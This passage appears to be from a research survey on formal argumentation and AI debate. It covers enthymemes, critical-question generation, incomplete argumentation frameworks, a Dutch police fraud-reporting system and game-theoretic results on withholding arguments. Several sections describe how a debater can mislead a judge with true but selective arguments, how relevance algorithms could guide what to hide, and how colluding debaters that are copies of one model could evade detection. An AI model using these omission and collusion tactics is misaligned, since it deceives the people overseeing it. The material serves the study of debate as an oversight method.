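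*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) formally defines the missing parts of an argument. An explicit argument is a pair (P, c) of stated premises and a conclusion. The annotator adds a set Δ of unstated factual premises and of conditionals that license the inference. In the drug example, P is {w1, w2}, c is e, and Δ contains t and the conditional (w1 ∧ w2 ∧ t) ⊃ e. Together P and Δ entail c. However, entailment is easy to obtain, since adding (w1 ∧ w2) ⊃ e would also make the argument valid while hiding the assumption about typical trials. Entailment is therefore a mechanical check in this definition, and known patterns of argument limit what an annotator may add.

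Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, automate part of this work. A language model proposes an unstated premise, a parser and translator turn the sentences into logical formulas, and a solver checks whether the premises entail the claim. They test how well the method selects the correct unstated premise on two sets of enthymemes. Such a solver could confirm that t completes the drug argument, but not that t is true. Once t is explicit, though, the judge could put it to the debater, who must defend it or give up the inference.

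### A hidden exception in a debate game

Sakama's debate game, which he later wrote as a logic program, makes this kind of assumption part of the rule. Logic programs consist of rules such as

¬dark ← light, not broken

which means that it was not dark if there was a light and there is no reason to believe that the light was broken. A player gives up any of its own rules that an undefeated new argument undercuts. After the opening claim, every move must present an argument that defeats the previous one. A player who cannot answer loses.

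In Sakama's example, a prosecutor claims that a suspect is guilty because he had a motive. The defence answers that there is no evidence. The prosecutor produces an eyewitness, and the defence replies that the testimony is not credible because the night was dark. An honest prosecutor has no answer and loses, but a dishonest one says that the witness saw the suspect by the light of the victim's apartment, knowing that this light was broken. The stated fact is true because there was a light, and the omitted fact that it was broken is the exception written into the rule. The defence does not know the light was broken, so it cannot use that fact to expose the claim.

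Sakama sorts claims by how they relate to the player's own beliefs. A claim is credible if the player believes its conclusion for the reason given. It is incredible if its conclusion holds under some but not all consistent readings of the player's rules. It is incorrect if the player does not believe its conclusion but the conclusion is compatible with the player's beliefs, and false if the conclusion contradicts those beliefs. By these definitions, the prosecutor's last claim is incorrect. Sakama uses "misleading" only for an argument whose conclusion the player believes but whose stated reason the player knows fails. This is much narrower than the usual sense, and he considers such claims useless for winning because the player could reach the same conclusion honestly.

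If neither player's rules contain "not", every claim in the game is credible. This agrees with Caminada's observation that deception by omission needs defeasible reasoning. Sakama also finds that an honest player wins if it starts with all of its opponent's rules and more. This result would reassure the designer of an AI debate only if the honest side had more information, but debaters that are copies of one model have much the same information. The classes concern the conclusions that players state, so a player who says only that there was a light makes a credible claim, whatever the hearers infer.

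### Argument schemes and critical questions

A judge who has heard argument A but doesn't know about B can still ask how the debater chose its trials. The philosopher Douglas Walton and his colleagues catalogued such questions. *TRACE* (2026) describes their catalogue as some sixty argumentation schemes, common patterns of presumptive argument, each with critical questions about where the pattern tends to fail. We can treat a scheme as a defeasible rule and a critical question as a pointer to a possible attack.

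*Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) lists the critical questions for an argument from expert opinion, in which someone says that you don't need sunscreen today because Dr Smith considers it unnecessary in May. The table sorts these questions by the attack that an unfavourable answer would supply.

| Critical question | Attack |
|---|---|
| What were Dr Smith's exact words? Can we check them? | Undermines the premise |
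| Is Dr Smith an expert in skin care? | Undercuts the step |
| Is Dr Smith trustworthy? Might Dr Smith be biased? | Undercuts the step |
| Do other experts in skin care agree? | Rebuts the conclusion |
| Does the claim fit what we know about the sun in May? | Rebuts the conclusion |

Some of these entries depend on how we write the argument. If we add "Dr Smith is an expert" as an unstated premise, the question about expertise becomes an attack on a premise.

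For the drug argument, a similar list would include questions about how many trials there were, how the debater chose two of them, and what the others found. The judge can ask these without knowing about the eight failures. This helps because no calculation on the disclosed graph can show what is missing from it. But the questions don't supply the answers, and a list drawn up in advance covers only the exceptions its compilers foresaw. For most of the catalogue, according to *TRACE*, there is no formal test for an answer, so someone must judge it on its merits.

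### Language models as questioners

A general list still has to be fitted to a particular argument. *Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2024) proposed this as a task for language models, and the 2025 workshop on argument mining (ArgMining) ran a competition on it. *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from thirteen teams. Each system took a passage from a real discussion and generated three questions about it.

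The data consisted of 220 passages from the 2016 US presidential debates, Reddit, the BBC programme *Moral Maze* and discussions of airline policy. The organisers had collected nearly 5,000 reference questions, some from Walton's templates and some from a language model. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled each question useful, unhelpful or invalid. A question counted as useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the passage. In a trial of the guidelines, two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The labels are therefore partly a matter of opinion.

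Teams developed their systems on 186 passages and competed on the other 34. A program compared every new question with the reference questions and gave it the label of the closest match. The organisers hand-labelled the unmatched questions in each team's best entry. The winning entry scored 67.6%, the runner-up 62.7%, and two simple baselines 52.9% and 44.1%. Each entry had three questions for each of the 34 passages, so the winner wrote 69 useful questions out of 102 and the better baseline wrote 54. Automatic scoring alone gave the winner only 50.0%, because many of its useful questions were missing from the reference list.

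*ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases et al., 2025) describes the winning entry, which used one GPT-4o model to write eight questions and another to choose three. For half of the eight, the instructions included the passage's argument schemes. In preliminary tests with smaller models, 57.7% of the chosen questions were useful when no candidates were written with schemes, 56.5% when all were, and 62.4% when the two sets of candidates were combined. Other teams had mixed results, and one found that schemes made its questions rigid and repetitive. Schemes seem to work better when they are added to free questioning than when they replace it.

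Choosing among the questions was harder than writing them. In another test, Favero and colleagues compared three ways of picking from the same candidates. The chosen questions were useful 55.9% of the time when picked at random, 59.3% when picked by a model, and 93.5% when picked by a selector that could see the labels. The candidates therefore included many useful questions that the model did not recognise. Calvo Figueras and Agerri found a similar weakness when they asked models to label questions without a reference list. Agreement with human labels never exceeded a kappa of 0.1. One team in the competition had two models debate whether a question was useful while a third decided, and this worked less well than asking a single model. A judge in AI debate has to make the same kind of choice, because an opponent can raise many possible omissions and only some will matter.

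Calvo Figueras and Agerri also tested eleven models without tuning them for the task. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 56.7% across three automatic scoring methods. HiTZ's *Critical Questions Generation Leaderboard* accepts later systems, but it counts unmatched questions as invalid, so its scores are not comparable with the hand-checked 67.6%. All these models are now old, and current ones would probably do better. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) applies the winning design to an essay tutor. Several generators propose questions about weaknesses in a student's essay, and a model selects one. After relevance, the tutor gives highest priority to questions the student can answer without outside research. That makes sense for a tutor, but a debate judge who did the same would tend to pass over the question about unreported trials.

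In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to the drug example, with models playing justices of the US Supreme Court. They planted ten types of flaw in lawyers' statements and recorded whether the simulated justice challenged them. The best models caught over 80% of the flaws in seven of the ten types, but every model did poorly on flaws involving sampling or numbers, which include the types closest to choosing two trials out of ten. Instructions to challenge even minor logical errors helped, but open web search did not reliably help. In a separate test, lawyers abandoned their own case and argued for the other side, and the simulated justices objected less than 10% of the time, which suggests that a model may fail to question an argument even when the problem is conspicuous.

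These experiments measure the quality of questions, but not whether judges reach the right verdict more often once a debater has answered the questions.

### Meaning that the rules do not capture

In ASPIC+, conclusions come from premises, but hearers also draw conclusions from a speaker's choice of what to say. If a debater reports two trials, a hearer who expects it to follow Grice's rule will infer that no other trials are worth mentioning. Philosophers call this unstated suggestion an implicature. Someone can add the implicature to the model as premise t, but only after noticing it, and the debater can object that it never said t.

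Vague words cause a different problem. Trial 1 may have "worked" in the sense that the drug lowered cholesterol, and trial 2 in the sense that it prevented heart attacks. If we write both results with the same predicate, the formal argument treats them as two successes of the same kind. An opponent can ask for two predicates, and the debater can reply that the distinction is irrelevant. Emphasis makes no difference in ASPIC+ or in Dung's graphs.

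Even clear sentences leave room for dispute over the rules and their ranking. In one of Modgil and Prakken's examples, a professor is snoring in a library. One rule counts snoring as misbehaviour, a second allows the library to exclude people who misbehave, and a third forbids it to exclude professors. The first rule ranks lowest and the second highest. The library may exclude the professor if we compare only the last rule in each argument, but not if we compare the weakest parts of each argument. Modgil and Prakken report the view that the first method suits legal rules, but the second seems better for another of their examples, which has the same form and concerns whether a fitness enthusiast born in Scotland likes whisky. The form of the arguments therefore doesn't determine which method to use.

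*Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) notes that one argument may have several faithful reconstructions, and that building a reliable automatic evaluator for them is a key challenge. In a debate, each side would favour the reconstruction that helps its answer. The debater with two successful trials would write "two trials succeeded" as an axiom and its inference as a strong rule. Its opponent would insist that the reconstruction include the premise that the trials are typical. The judge would have to choose between the two versions before any calculation could begin.

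## Reasoning about arguments nobody has disclosed

A judge who has heard only that the newspaper predicts sun cannot tell whether the speaker left anything out. But the judge can list arguments the speaker might have left out, calculate whether any would change the verdict, and start by asking about those that would. If none would, the judge doesn't need to ask about them.

### Incomplete frameworks and their completions

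An incomplete argumentation framework is a tuple ⟨A, A?, R, R?⟩. A contains the arguments that certainly exist, and A? those that may exist. R contains the attacks that certainly hold if both of their arguments exist, and R? those that may hold. A completion is an ordinary Dung framework that resolves every uncertainty. Its arguments are all of A and some subset of A?. Its attacks are all those in R between these arguments, and some subset of those in R? between them. An argument is possibly accepted if it is accepted in at least one completion, and necessarily accepted if it is accepted in all of them.

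In the forecast example, a judge who has heard only P but suspects that U and T exist has A = {P} and A? = {U, T}. All three attacks are in R, and R? is empty. The four completions are the same graphs as the four disclosures from earlier. P is therefore accepted in one completion, undecided in one and rejected in two, so it is possibly but not necessarily accepted.

Uncertain attacks are useful when the judge has heard an argument but doesn't know whether it counts against another one. Suppose a debater mentions that the paper has had a few bad days. The judge can put this remark in A and its attack on P in R?. If these are the only two arguments, P is accepted in one completion and rejected in the other, so the judge should ask how many bad days there were. The framework can therefore represent doubt about what a vague sentence implies, if someone has noticed that doubt.

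A framework with n uncertain arguments and attacks in total can have up to 2ⁿ completions, as *A Note on Rich Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks* (2020) points out, so twenty uncertain elements can produce over a million graphs. The total is smaller if some uncertain attacks involve uncertain arguments, because an attack cannot appear without both of its arguments.

### Stability and relevance

An argument is stable if it has the same status in every completion. (Proofs about debate protocols use "stability" for something different.) Researchers first defined this property for structured argumentation, and Mailly and Rossit extended it to abstract graphs in *Stability in Abstract Argumentation* (2020). They suggested that a negotiating agent could use it to recognise when to stop bargaining and accept an offer. Odekerken, Borg and Bex refined the definition in *Justification, stability and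 relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks* so that an argument can be stably accepted, rejected or undecided.

P is not stable in the forecast example. If the judge confirms that U exists, two completions remain, one with P and U and one with all three arguments. P is rejected in both, so it is now stable and T can no longer affect its status. If the judge confirms T first, P is undecided in one of the remaining completions and rejected in the other, so the judge still has to ask about U.

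Odekerken and her co-authors use this idea to define relevance. A partial completion settles some doubts and leaves the rest open. It is minimal for a given status if it makes the argument stable with that status and would no longer do so if we left any more of the doubts open. Adding an uncertain argument is relevant to a status if some minimal partial completion for that status includes the argument, and removing it is relevant if some minimal partial completion excludes it. P has one minimal partial completion for each status:

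- P is stably rejected once U is confirmed.
- P is stably undecided once T is confirmed and U is ruled out.
- P is stably accepted once both U and T are ruled out.

A quicker test is to look for a completion without the argument in which P lacks a given status but gains it when the argument is added. If there is one, adding the argument is relevant to that status. Adding U to the graph that contains only P changes P from accepted to rejected, so adding U is relevant to rejection. Adding T to the same graph only makes P undecided, and if U is already there, P is rejected with or without T, so adding T is irrelevant to rejection.

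### Which question to ask first

These results give the judge an order for questions, but the order depends on what the judge wants to know.

| The judge's question | After confirming U | After confirming T |
|---|---|---|
| Is P accepted, undecided or rejected? | Settled: rejected | Open: undecided or rejected |
| Is P accepted or not? | Settled: not accepted | Settled: not accepted |
| What weather should I expect? | Open: nothing in particular, or rain | Open: nothing in particular, or rain |

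Suppose U exists with probability p, and every question gets a truthful answer. To find the exact status of P, a judge who starts with U needs one question if U exists and two if it doesn't, an average of 2 − p. A judge who starts with T always needs two. If U is 70% likely to exist, the averages are 1.3 and 2. A judge who only wants to know whether P is accepted should start with whichever argument is more likely to exist, since either one prevents P from being accepted. A judge who wants to know whether to expect rain, sun or nothing in particular needs both answers, so the order makes no difference.

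The judge in an AI debate usually has to choose between two answers, and that task is closest to the third question. A judge who stops as soon as P is stably rejected still has no forecast.

Xiong and Zhang (2025), in *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments*, study which doubts the judge must settle whatever happens. They consider whole sets of arguments, and call an addition or removal strongly relevant if every route to the desired stable result requires it. In the forecast example, {P} is the grounded extension only if neither U nor T exists, so ruling out U and ruling out T are each strongly relevant to showing that it is. Confirming either U or T is enough to show that it isn't, so neither confirmation is strongly relevant to that result. For grounded extensions, a computer can check strong relevance in polynomial time.

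### How hard the calculations are

A computer can find the grounded extension of an ordinary framework in polynomial time. Baumeister, Neugebauer and Rothe, in *Credulous and Skeptical Acceptance in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks*, found that uncertainty makes deciding acceptance significantly harder in almost all the cases they studied.

For the grounded extension, deciding whether an argument is stable with a given status is coNP-complete, and deciding whether an addition or removal is relevant is NP-complete. In an NP problem, every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly, and in a coNP problem, every "no" does. Complete problems are the hardest in their class, and no known method solves them quickly in every case. Problems about preferred extensions can be harder still. For example, deciding what is relevant to whether an argument belongs to every preferred extension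 is two levels above NP in the standard hierarchy of complexity classes.

Debate can make these questions easier for a judge to settle. To show that P is not stably accepted, an opponent needs to name only one completion in which P is not accepted, and the judge can check it by computing a single grounded extension. Alice can claim that her argument is safe against everything on the list, and Bob can try to find a combination that defeats it. If Bob is capable enough to find one whenever it exists, one exchange settles a question that the judge might have been unable to settle alone. For relevance, the side claiming that U matters can prove it by naming a completion in which U makes the difference. In both cases, the two sides must already agree on the list of possible arguments and on which ones attack which.

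Computers can also handle many practical cases directly. In *Finding Relevant Updates in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks*, Odekerken gives what she describes as the first algorithms for listing every relevant argument and attack. They translate the problem into a logic program in which a solver guesses a completion, adds the argument and checks whether the status changes. She reports promising results even with many uncertain items. She also suggests that agents trying to persuade someone could use the algorithms to choose arguments that favour their own position. A dishonest debater could also use them to choose which arguments to hide. In the forecast example, P is accepted only if both U and T are absent, so a debater who wants the judge to expect sun could learn from the calculation to hide both.

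### Online fraud reports at the Dutch police

Since September 2019, the Dutch police have used a system based on stability and relevance to take reports of online trade fraud, such as fake web shops and sellers who never deliver. *Arguing with incomplete information* (Odekerken, 2024) describes the system and the problem it addresses. The police receive tens of thousands of these complaints a year. People who filled in the old web form often left out legally important facts, so analysts had to contact them.

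In one of Odekerken's invented examples, a buyer agreed to have a PlayStation posted to him and has received nothing after two weeks. He does not say whether he paid. In a simplified version of the rules, a complaint counts as fraud if the buyer paid, the goods did not arrive and the seller used a trick such as a fake tracking code. Whether he paid could therefore change the outcome.

The system handles a complaint in five steps:

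1. The complainant describes what happened in ordinary language.
2. Text-matching rules extract facts from the description, and the complainant corrects any mistakes.
3. An ASPIC+ argumentation system builds arguments for and against seven possible outcomes. These include accepting the complaint, passing it to a human expert, treating it as a civil matter and rejecting it.
4. An algorithm checks whether the status of every outcome is stable. If not, a second algorithm lists the facts that could still make a difference, and the system asks about the one with the highest priority.
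5. When all seven outcomes are stable, the questions stop and the complainant receives advice.

Domain experts set the order of priority in advance, according to Odekerken's chapter in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (eds. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Castagna and colleagues, 2023). The system therefore skips irrelevant questions but, unlike the calculation for U and T, does not try to minimise the expected number of questions.

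The argumentation system has 43 rules and can query 15 facts. Each fact may be true, false or still unknown, which would give 3¹⁵, or about 14.3 million, states. Excluding impossible combinations, such as a fake proof of delivery for someone who ordered nothing, leaves about 5.4 million. These facts and rules yield 126 arguments.

Deciding stability exactly is coNP-complete here too, and in *Approximating Stability for Applied Argument-based Inquiry*, Odekerken, Bex and colleagues (2022) cite efficiency problems as a reason why such systems had not spread. They therefore use a fast approximation. It may fail to recognise that a case has become stable, which can lead to an unnecessary question, but it never mistakes an unstable case for a stable one, so it doesn't stop the questioning too early. In a test on 160,000 sets of facts, the algorithm took an average of 1.7 milliseconds each.

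The system can also explain a rejection briefly. The developers calculated the smallest sets of facts that guarantee rejection whatever else is true, and wrote an explanation for each. The complainant sees the explanation that matches their answers. A judge could use the same method to give reasons for a verdict without repeating the whole debate.

People have used the system more than 300,000 times. Human analysts, who typically decide without relying on its advice, agree with it on about 85% of submitted complaints. Users who answered a poll in the early years gave it an average score of 4.3 out of 5. These results are encouraging, but they are for the whole system and do not show how much the stopping rule contributed. The agreement rate also leaves out anyone who followed advice not to submit a complaint, so it is least informative about people the system may have wrongly turned away.

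Some of the disagreements arise because analysts have newer information. For example, the police may have investigated a web shop after earlier complaints and found it fraudulent. The system stopped asking questions because nothing the complainant could add would change its advice, but the police findings led the analyst to a different decision. A verdict is stable only with respect to the possibilities included in the model.

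### What the police system has that a debate lacks

The police system uses a fixed set of rules based on one article of the Dutch criminal code. The developers know in advance every fact its questions can cover and every argument those facts can produce. In an open debate, either side can introduce a new fact or rule, or a new reason to doubt an existing one.

A complainant usually knows whether they paid, and the system treats their answers as axioms, which no argument can attack. In a debate, the answers would instead come from two parties that each want to win. A second police tool, which classifies suspicious web shops, allows for more doubt. It extracts facts from a site automatically, but an analyst can correct them, and the tool shows which corrections or further checks could matter. The analyst's position is closer to that of a judge who may have misunderstood part of a debate, although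 the analyst can still investigate the shop independently.

Even with a single type of crime, the developers found it hard to write rules for counterarguments. The rules for recognising fraud were relatively straightforward, but it was difficult to decide what an exception should attack. Police guidance says that a complainant should wait at least five days after the promised delivery date, and a shorter wait is a reason not to accept a complaint of fraud. When the developers extended the system to attempted fraud, where the buyer notices the trick and doesn't pay, they had to decide whether a short wait should count against those complaints too. The domain experts found this hard to answer. The developers then built a tool to show them the effects of each fact and asked them to judge sample cases. A debate judge would have to make such decisions during the debate, and for subjects that nobody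 has modelled.

### Detecting omissions from the text

Software that recognises omissions directly from a speaker's words would avoid the need to build a graph. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluations for language models, describes a test that simulates conversations between users and models and uses a detector to label each response as fully truthful, partially truthful (for example because of an omission) or entirely false. The models' truthfulness varied even when they were explicitly instructed to be truthful or deceptive.

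Like a judge, a detector needs some information about what is missing. In a simulated conversation, the experimenters can supply that information because they wrote the scenario. The detector's task is then easier than a judge's, since it can compare what the speaker said with what the speaker knew. Outside a simulation, the detector might already have information that the paper is unreliable, or find it by searching. In either case, the detector has supplied the missing argument, and the judge can add U to the graph.

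A detector could also learn which kinds of statement tend to be selective, such as that advertisers who cite two successful trials have often run more. This would be a reason to ask about other trials, but it would also cast suspicion on an honest debater whose drug has had only two. A warning label such as "partially truthful" would be of limited use to the judge unless it indicated what might be missing, because the label alone does not show whether the omitted fact would change the verdict.

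### Who supplies the possible arguments?

The main objection to using incomplete frameworks in debate is that someone has to list the possible arguments first. If A? and R? are both empty, there is only one completion, so every argument is stable. The friend who heard P and could think of no reason to doubt it would calculate that P is stably accepted, so he would still be misled and would have a calculation to support his confidence.

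A partial list of possible arguments can fail in the same way. Suppose the judge confirms U, finds that P is stably rejected and stops, without knowing that the paper hired a much better forecaster last month. Call this argument V. It attacks U, because the paper's old record is no longer a good guide, and nothing attacks V. In the graph containing P, U and V, the grounded extension is {P, V}, so P is accepted again. If V had been on the list, confirming U would not have settled the status of P.

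The judge also cannot solve the problem by adding a catch-all argument X, "There is some unknown reason to distrust this". If X might exist, and would attack P without being attacked itself, then P cannot be stably accepted until someone rules out X. Nobody can rule out every unknown reason, so no argument open to such an attack would ever be stably accepted. A useful list of possible arguments has to contain specific ones that somebody can check.

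In AI debate, the opposing debater should supply the undisclosed arguments, because it has a strong incentive to find whatever would defeat the other side and is as capable as the debater that left them out. If it knows about U, it can disclose it, and the judge can work out whether U matters. The judge can also use relevance to keep the debate short. Once U is established and nothing on the list attacks it, an argument about whether the television forecast was up to date cannot affect the status of P.

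This reply works well when the opponent knows the missing fact and the judge can check it, as with a paper's past forecasts or the results of registered drug trials, which are on record. If the judge cannot check U, the opponent's statement only raises a possibility nobody had thought of, so the judge learns that U matters but still doesn't know whether it is true.

A dishonest opponent can also exploit the list by inventing objections that would affect the result. Formal relevance excludes only arguments that could not affect it. Any possible argument that attacks P and has no attackers of its own is relevant unless P is already bound to be rejected. An opponent that wants to stop the judge from accepting P can therefore raise ten such objections. The judge must rule out all ten before P is stably accepted, and confirming any one of them defeats P.

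Probabilities would help here, but an incomplete framework does not contain any. Suppose the ten objections are independent and each has a 10% chance of being true. P then survives with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If each chance is only 1%, that rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The graph is the same in both cases, and P is unstable in both. A judge with limited time would reasonably accept P in the second case and keep asking questions in the first, so stability is too strict to be the only rule for ending a debate.

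Both debaters will miss some omissions. For example, two copies of one model may both be unaware that the paper has a new forecaster, or may both consider it unimportant. Their agreement would then make P look stably rejected when it isn't. Competition only gives a debater a reason to reveal what it already knows.

A critical-question generator can fill some of these gaps, because it can produce a question about the paper's reliability without having the answer. The judge can turn each question into a possible argument by imagining an unfavourable answer, and then use relevance to decide which to ask first. This might compensate for models' difficulty in choosing among their own questions. But someone still has to judge what each unfavourable answer would attack before relevance can be calculated. Language models could draft the graph of attacks, but if the generator and both debaters are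 built from the same model, they may all overlook the same things.

A direct question has another advantage. If the judge asks a debater that knows about U whether it has any reason to doubt the paper's forecasts, the debater must disclose U, lie or avoid the question. A lie gives the opponent a false statement to refute, and Irving and colleagues designed debate for that kind of task. If the debater avoids the question, U stays undisclosed and the judge must decide what to infer from the evasion.

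## Game theory of withholding arguments

A debater that evades the judge's question expects to gain by withholding an argument. Game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when that expectation is correct, what a judge can infer from silence, and how much these conclusions depend on the length of the debate.

### When hiding an argument pays

*A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics* (Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, 2009) answers this question for judges who use the grounded extension. In its model, each agent has a set of arguments and wants the judge to accept one of them, called its focal argument. The agents simultaneously disclose as many of their arguments as they like, and the judge calculates the grounded extension of the combined graph. Agents can hide arguments but cannot invent them, because a verifier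 would catch the invention and exclude the agent.

Their example has four abstract arguments in a chain, to which we can give the following content.

| Argument | Content | Attacks | Held by |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | A trial found that the drug works, so it works | none | manufacturer |
| M | An inspector reported that the trial's laboratory mixed up samples | D | rival company |
| W | The inspector has withdrawn the report | M | laboratory |
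| L | The inspector withdrew it only because of a threat to sue | W | manufacturer |

Each party wants the judge to accept its own focal argument, which for the manufacturer is D. If everyone discloses everything, the grounded extension is {L, M}. The threat (L) discredits the withdrawal (W), so the judge accepts the report (M) and rejects D. If the manufacturer hides L, the grounded extension is {W, D} and the manufacturer wins. All the disclosed premises are true, so this is a misleading-but-true argument. The same strategy also works with two parties if the manufacturer holds W as well and discloses only D and W.

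Rahwan and colleagues call a debate strategy-proof if disclosing everything is at least as good for each agent as any other choice, whatever the others disclose. Let Aᵢ be the arguments that agent i has, aᵢ its focal argument, A₋ᵢ any arguments the others might disclose, and GE(X) the grounded extension of the graph containing the arguments in X. Their theorem is that the debate is strategy-proof if and only if, for every agent i, every subset S of Aᵢ and every A₋ᵢ,

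aᵢ ∉ GE(Aᵢ ∪ A₋ᵢ) implies aᵢ ∉ GE((Aᵢ \ S) ∪ A₋ᵢ).

In other words, if an agent's focal argument fails when the agent discloses everything, it must also fail when the agent hides any of its arguments. The example violates this condition with S = {L}.

Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to apply, because checking it means considering every possible disclosure, so they prove a simpler result. One argument indirectly attacks another if a chain with an odd number of attacks leads from the first to the second. If no agent holds an argument that directly or indirectly attacks its own focal argument, the debate is strategy-proof. This is true even if agents don't know which arguments the others hold. In the example, the chain from L to D has three attacks, so the manufacturer holds an argument that indirectly attacks its own focal argument.

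The simpler condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the manufacturer also has an independent audit that rechecked every sample and found no mix-up. The audit attacks M, and nothing attacks the audit, so D succeeds whether or not the manufacturer discloses the threat. The manufacturer still holds an argument that indirectly attacks D, but gains nothing by hiding it.

A lemma in the proof could help an opponent look for omissions. Adding an argument to a graph can remove a focal argument from the grounded extension only if the new argument attacks it directly or indirectly. So if a debater has won by hiding something, at least one hidden argument must have an odd-length chain of attacks to the winning argument. That chain may pass through arguments that other people hold, as the one from L to D does.

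A debater defending a wrong answer will often fail the simpler condition. The speaker in the forecast story fails it because he wants his friend to accept P but holds U, which attacks P. Similarly, a capable AI debater defending a wrong answer will often know what is wrong with it, and so have something to hide. If agents can invent arguments as well as hide them, Rahwan and colleagues need a further condition, that no argument outside an agent's own set directly or indirectly defends its focal argument. An open debate would hardly ever satisfy this, since a debater can nearly always invent a helpful argument.

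Withholding arguments is less effective if both debaters hold the same ones. Suppose they can disclose as many arguments as they like, cannot invent any, and want opposite verdicts on D. Either debater can then show the judge the full graph by disclosing everything, so neither can count on a better result than the full graph would give it. The manufacturer's trick fails against an opponent that also knows about the threat and has time to mention it.

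### Taking turns with private arguments

In many real disputes, the parties know different things and speak in turn. *Strategic Argumentation* (Governatori, Maher and Olivieri, 2021) studies a game in which two players add arguments from their private stocks to a common pool. One player wants the judge to accept a certain argument, and the other wants to prevent this. On each turn, a player must add one or more arguments that leave the verdict in its favour, or it loses. *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation* (2020) points out that privacy is an advantage in this game, since neither player knows what the other could say next.

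Disclosing an argument can also give the opponent material for a reply. In one of Governatori and colleagues' examples, a murder suspect says his identity card was at the scene because someone had stolen it. He later offers the alibi that he was at a certain facility at the time. The prosecutor replies that nobody can enter that facility without a card, so the card cannot have been stolen. The prosecutor could not have made this reply before hearing the alibi.

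Withholding arguments can help or hurt a player. Governatori and colleagues give one set of rules with which a player wins by stating a single rule and loses by stating all of them, and another with which the opposite is true. The player therefore has to work out which arguments to disclose, and thirty private arguments have over a billion subsets. Under the grounded extension, deciding whether a player has any move that gives it the verdict it wants is NP-complete, even though a computer can quickly calculate the verdict for any particular selection.

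A move that succeeds now may fail after the opponent's reply, and planning for every reply is even harder than finding a move that succeeds now. Even if a player knows all of the opponent's arguments, deciding whether it has a guaranteed winning strategy is PSPACE-complete. The same need to plan for every reply to every move underlies Irving and colleagues' result that debate with optimal play can settle every problem in PSPACE. A debater with limited computing power may fall well short of optimal play.

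Governatori and colleagues ask whether this difficulty could discourage corruption, an idea they take from research on rigged elections. They consider two kinds:

- In espionage, a player learns the opponent's private arguments and uses them to plan a win.
- In collusion, the players agree on who will win and choose moves that look like honest play.

Under the grounded extension, exploiting either kind of corruption is computationally harder than playing honestly, assuming, as most complexity theorists do, that the relevant complexity classes differ.

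The rules of this game allow players to hide arguments, so hiding them does not count as corruption and these results offer no protection against it. An honest player also has to solve the same kind of problem as a deceptive one. The results concern the worst case, as Governatori and colleagues acknowledge, and many cases are easy. The manufacturer with two arguments, for example, can easily find its best selection. In AI debate, two copies of one model may know each other's arguments without espionage. That would leave only the difficulty of planning as an obstacle, and more computing power reduces it.

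One remedy for collusion would make omissions worse. In one example, a player deliberately loses by adding a needless argument that blocks a reply it will need later. Governatori and colleagues therefore consider a rule that forbids a player to disclose a set of arguments if a smaller part of it would have sufficed. This rule never harms an honest player's chances of winning, but it would require the manufacturer not to disclose the threat to sue, since L is never needed to defend D. An auditor who wants to prevent collusion would therefore want a different rule from a judge who wants to see the full graph.

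Even with such rules, some collusion is undetectable. A player may have two reasonable moves, one of which loses because of arguments the opponent has not yet disclosed. No fair rule can forbid either move, so a colluding player can pick the losing one and appear to have lost by bad luck.

### Simulated dishonesty

In *Evaluation of Dishonest Argumentation based on an Opponent Model*, Kokusho and Takahashi investigated how often dishonesty is advantageous, which these theorems don't establish. They programmed the dialogue model in which Alice hid what she knew about Professor Charlie. They used five tree-shaped graphs, each with fewer than twenty arguments, and divided the arguments between a persuader and a listener. There were four types of division, with 50 cases each. For each case, they ran every possible dialogue and called the persuader dominant if it won at least as many dialogues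 as it lost.

One comparison was between persuaders who could use dishonest arguments and persuaders who could not, each facing a listener who could be dishonest. When the persuader had the full graph, being able to use dishonest arguments raised the share of cases in which it was dominant from 32% to 36% in one type and from 60% to 62% in another. When the listener had the full graph, the share was 40% in both types, whether or not the persuader could be dishonest. This makes sense because a persuader must know a counterargument to hide it, but the total difference is only three cases out of 200.

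Changing when players could pass made more difference. When Kokusho and Takahashi let them pass only if they had no other move, the share fell from 62% to 50% in one type and rose from 40% to 64% in another. They also found two cases in which the persuader could sometimes win, but only by being dishonest. The dishonest persuader's additional arguments gave it more chances to expose the listener's own dishonesty.

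Kokusho and Takahashi could not find a relationship between the starting graphs and the results, and left the question open. Their method may have made one hard to find. They counted every possible dialogue, which gives clumsy moves the same weight as clever ones, whereas a debater trained to win would look for the few dialogues in which deception succeeds. Their graphs also had no cycles, which excluded cases like the forecast example, where P and T attack each other.

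### A debate in which nobody can lie

Argument graphs have no natural measure of how wrong a judge is. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, use a model that does. In a feature debate, a world is a list of numbers w₁, w₂, … between 0 and 1, called features, and the question is the value of some function f of those features, also between 0 and 1. The model generalises the 2018 experiment in which the features were pixels and the question was which digit the image showed. A feature debate has four stages:

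1. Both debaters see the whole world, and each chooses an answer, a₁ or a₂.
2. They take turns revealing one feature each, for N rounds, so that the judge sees 2N features.
3. The judge calculates f̂, the expected value of f given the revealed features.
4. Debater 1 receives |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁| and debater 2 receives the negative of this, so whoever's answer is closer to the judge's belief wins.

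The debaters never lie about a feature, because the judge can check one feature per debate and would catch and punish any lie that the opponent points out. They can still choose which features to reveal, so the model isolates deception by withholding true information. It also gives the judge a great advantage, since the judge knows the correct probability of every possible world before the debate begins.

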